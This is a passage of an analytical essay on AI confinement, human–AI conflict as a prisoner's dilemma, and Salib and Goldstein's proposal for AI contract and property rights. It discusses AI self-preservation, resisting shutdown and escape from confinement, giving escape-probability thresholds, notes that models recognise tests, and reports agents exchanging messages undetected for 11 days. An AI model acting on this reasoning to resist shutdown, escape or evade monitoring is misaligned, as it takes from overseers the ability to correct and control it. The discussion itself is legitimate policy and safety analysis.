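How long the confinement would last depends on the tests. Suppose an AI starts with a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, and each year of testing would catch half of the remaining dangerous AIs. With the figures used above, the keepers should release it after six years of good results, when the chance has fallen to about 0.17 percent. If later tests have the same blind spots as earlier ones, the chance stops falling. The keepers then have to either release the AI or confine it forever, which would give up a century or more of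 benefits. If the AI would save 10 million lives a year for 100 years, permanent confinement saves lives on balance only if *u* is above 11 percent.

The same level of doubt about an AI may justify confining it temporarily but not permanently. However, temporary confinement tends to become permanent when no test could end it, and current tests are poorly suited to deciding when to end it because models often recognize them. Speed makes the problem worse, since six calendar years are 6,000 years for minds running at a thousand times real time. The keepers could shorten the time these minds experience by slowing the simulation, but they would then learn less about them each calendar year.

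### Nothing to lose

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, doubt that control alone can keep people safe. They note that under current law, an AI is the property of the company that made it. If its goals overlap with the company's by 40 percent, the company will want to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80 percent. A capable AI foresees this and has a reason to resist, since it can't achieve its goals after being shut down. Resistance leads people to use stronger measures, which the AI also foresees. Salib and Goldstein argue that each side's best strategy is therefore to disable or destroy the other first.

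This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, whether or not the other attacks, even though both would prefer peace to war. In this table of invented payoffs, the first number in each cell is for humans and the second is for AIs.

| | AIs keep the peace | AIs attack |
|---|---|---|
| Humans keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Humans attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AIs don't attack, humans get 5 by attacking and 3 by not attacking. If the AIs attack, humans get 1 by attacking and 0 by not attacking. The AIs face the same payoffs, so both sides attack and get 1 each, though each would get 3 if neither attacked. Threatening the AIs with punishment doesn't help much, because they already expect people to shut them down.

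A confined AI that expects deletion is in a similar position, and any chance of escape is better than none. Suppose its keepers offer it something worth *B* if it cooperates, while freedom is worth *V* to it and a failed attempt leaves it with nothing. It does better to cooperate unless its chance of escaping is above *B* / *V*. If the offer is worth a tenth as much as freedom, the AI should stay as long as its chance of escaping is below 10 percent. If it sees only a 50 percent chance that its keepers will honor the offer, the threshold falls to 5 percent.

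Boxes and agreements therefore work well together. A better box lowers the AI's chance of escape, so a modest offer is enough to keep it cooperative. A superintelligence with a 90 percent chance of escaping would want an offer worth nearly as much as freedom.

### The right to trade

Salib and Goldstein argue that offering AIs a legal right not to be shut down would probably fail, because people could not credibly promise to honour it as AIs became more capable, and because it would mostly benefit AIs at people's expense. They propose instead that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them, as corporations already can. They think AIs probably don't need political rights such as the vote.

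The proposal relies on many small deals between humans and AIs. For example, an AI might provide a cure for a cancer in return for computing power to use for its own goals. Each deal leaves both sides slightly better off, and both would lose all future deals by going to war. A contract in which they simply promised not to destroy each other would be worthless, because a side that had been destroyed could not sue.

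In the payoff table, trade adds *T* to what each side gets when both keep the peace. Once *T* is above 2, keeping the peace with a peaceful partner is better than attacking it. But a side that expects an attack still does better to attack, so trade doesn't guarantee peace. Each side should keep the peace only if it thinks the chance that the other will do so is above 1 / (*T* − 1). This threshold falls as trade becomes more valuable, from 50 percent when *T* is 3 to 10 percent when *T* is 11.

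The deals have to remain worthwhile for the AIs. Salib and Goldstein appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose an AI earns $1,000 an hour designing drugs and has some filing to do that would take it one hour and a person ten. If it pays a person $200 to do the filing and spends the hour designing drugs, it comes out $800 ahead. The AI therefore gains more by trading with people than by ignoring them, but it might gain even more by taking their land and energy to run more computers.

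Salib and Goldstein limit their claim to AIs of moderate power, which have some chance of defeating humanity but would run a real risk in trying. They accept that much stronger AIs may need nothing from us and have nothing to fear. They put today's systems in a weaker class that people can reliably control, for example by switching GPT-4 off instantly. The events of July 2026 complicate that example, because OpenAI could have switched its agents off at any time, but they exchanged messages for 11 days before its security monitoring detected them.

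According to Chalmers, the economist Robin Hanson argued in 2009 that it is more important for AIs to obey the law than to share our values. Laws already let people live in reasonable safety among strangers with very different values. Chalmers replies that an AI much more powerful than us would have little incentive to obey our laws, and that its own laws might protect us no better than ours protect ants. Laws work between parties that can hurt or help each other, so Hanson's view is strongest for AIs near our own level, and Chalmers's for superintelligence.

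Giving AIs rights would also give people a new way to control them. Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI with property has something to lose, so fines can deter it from fraud or violence. But AIs could also use their wealth to become more powerful. Salib and Goldstein think the incentive to keep trading would usually outweigh this danger, which is more plausible while people can still enforce the fines. Some American states have already moved in the opposite direction by banning legal personhood for AI, according to MINT.

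Agreements also require honesty, but Cannell's simbox depends on deceiving the AI. An AI that doesn't know people exist can't make an agreement with them, and when its makers reveal themselves, they will be asking for trust from a mind they have deceived all its life. Language models face a milder version of this problem. Developers place them in invented situations so often that a model has good reason to suspect that a generous offer is another test.

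### Agreements with many populations

Salib and Goldstein model the conflict as a game between two players, humans and AIs. They defend this by pointing out that many copies of one AI with the same goals could act as a single decision-maker, and that the first human-level AI might discourage investment in others. So far, however, rival companies have kept building their own leading AIs. With many separate populations, people would need an agreement with each one. If each of 100 agreements has an independent 99 percent chance of lasting, the chance that they all last is about 37 percent.

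Humans are also divided into groups that act separately. If one company breaks its promises, an AI that hears about it has less reason to trust other companies, even those that keep theirs. Salib and Goldstein note that even AIs that serve their owners perfectly could come into conflict if their owners are enemies. A treaty between humans and AIs would do little to prevent such a conflict.

Having many parties also has advantages. A company that deals with 50 populations has more to lose by cheating one of them, as long as the other 49 find out. People who can buy the same research from several populations are less dependent on any of them, and an AI thinking of breaking an agreement has to consider how the others would respond. Populations in sealed boxes would offer few of these benefits, since they couldn't learn how their keepers had treated anyone else.

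It may also be hard to say who the parties are. Salib and Goldstein leave open how to decide where one AI ends and another begins. If an AI with a bank account makes a million copies of itself, the law must determine whether they share the account and whether all of them are liable when one commits a crime. Deleting the guilty copy might not deter the rest, because an AI that cares only about its goal loses little when 999,999 others are still pursuing it.
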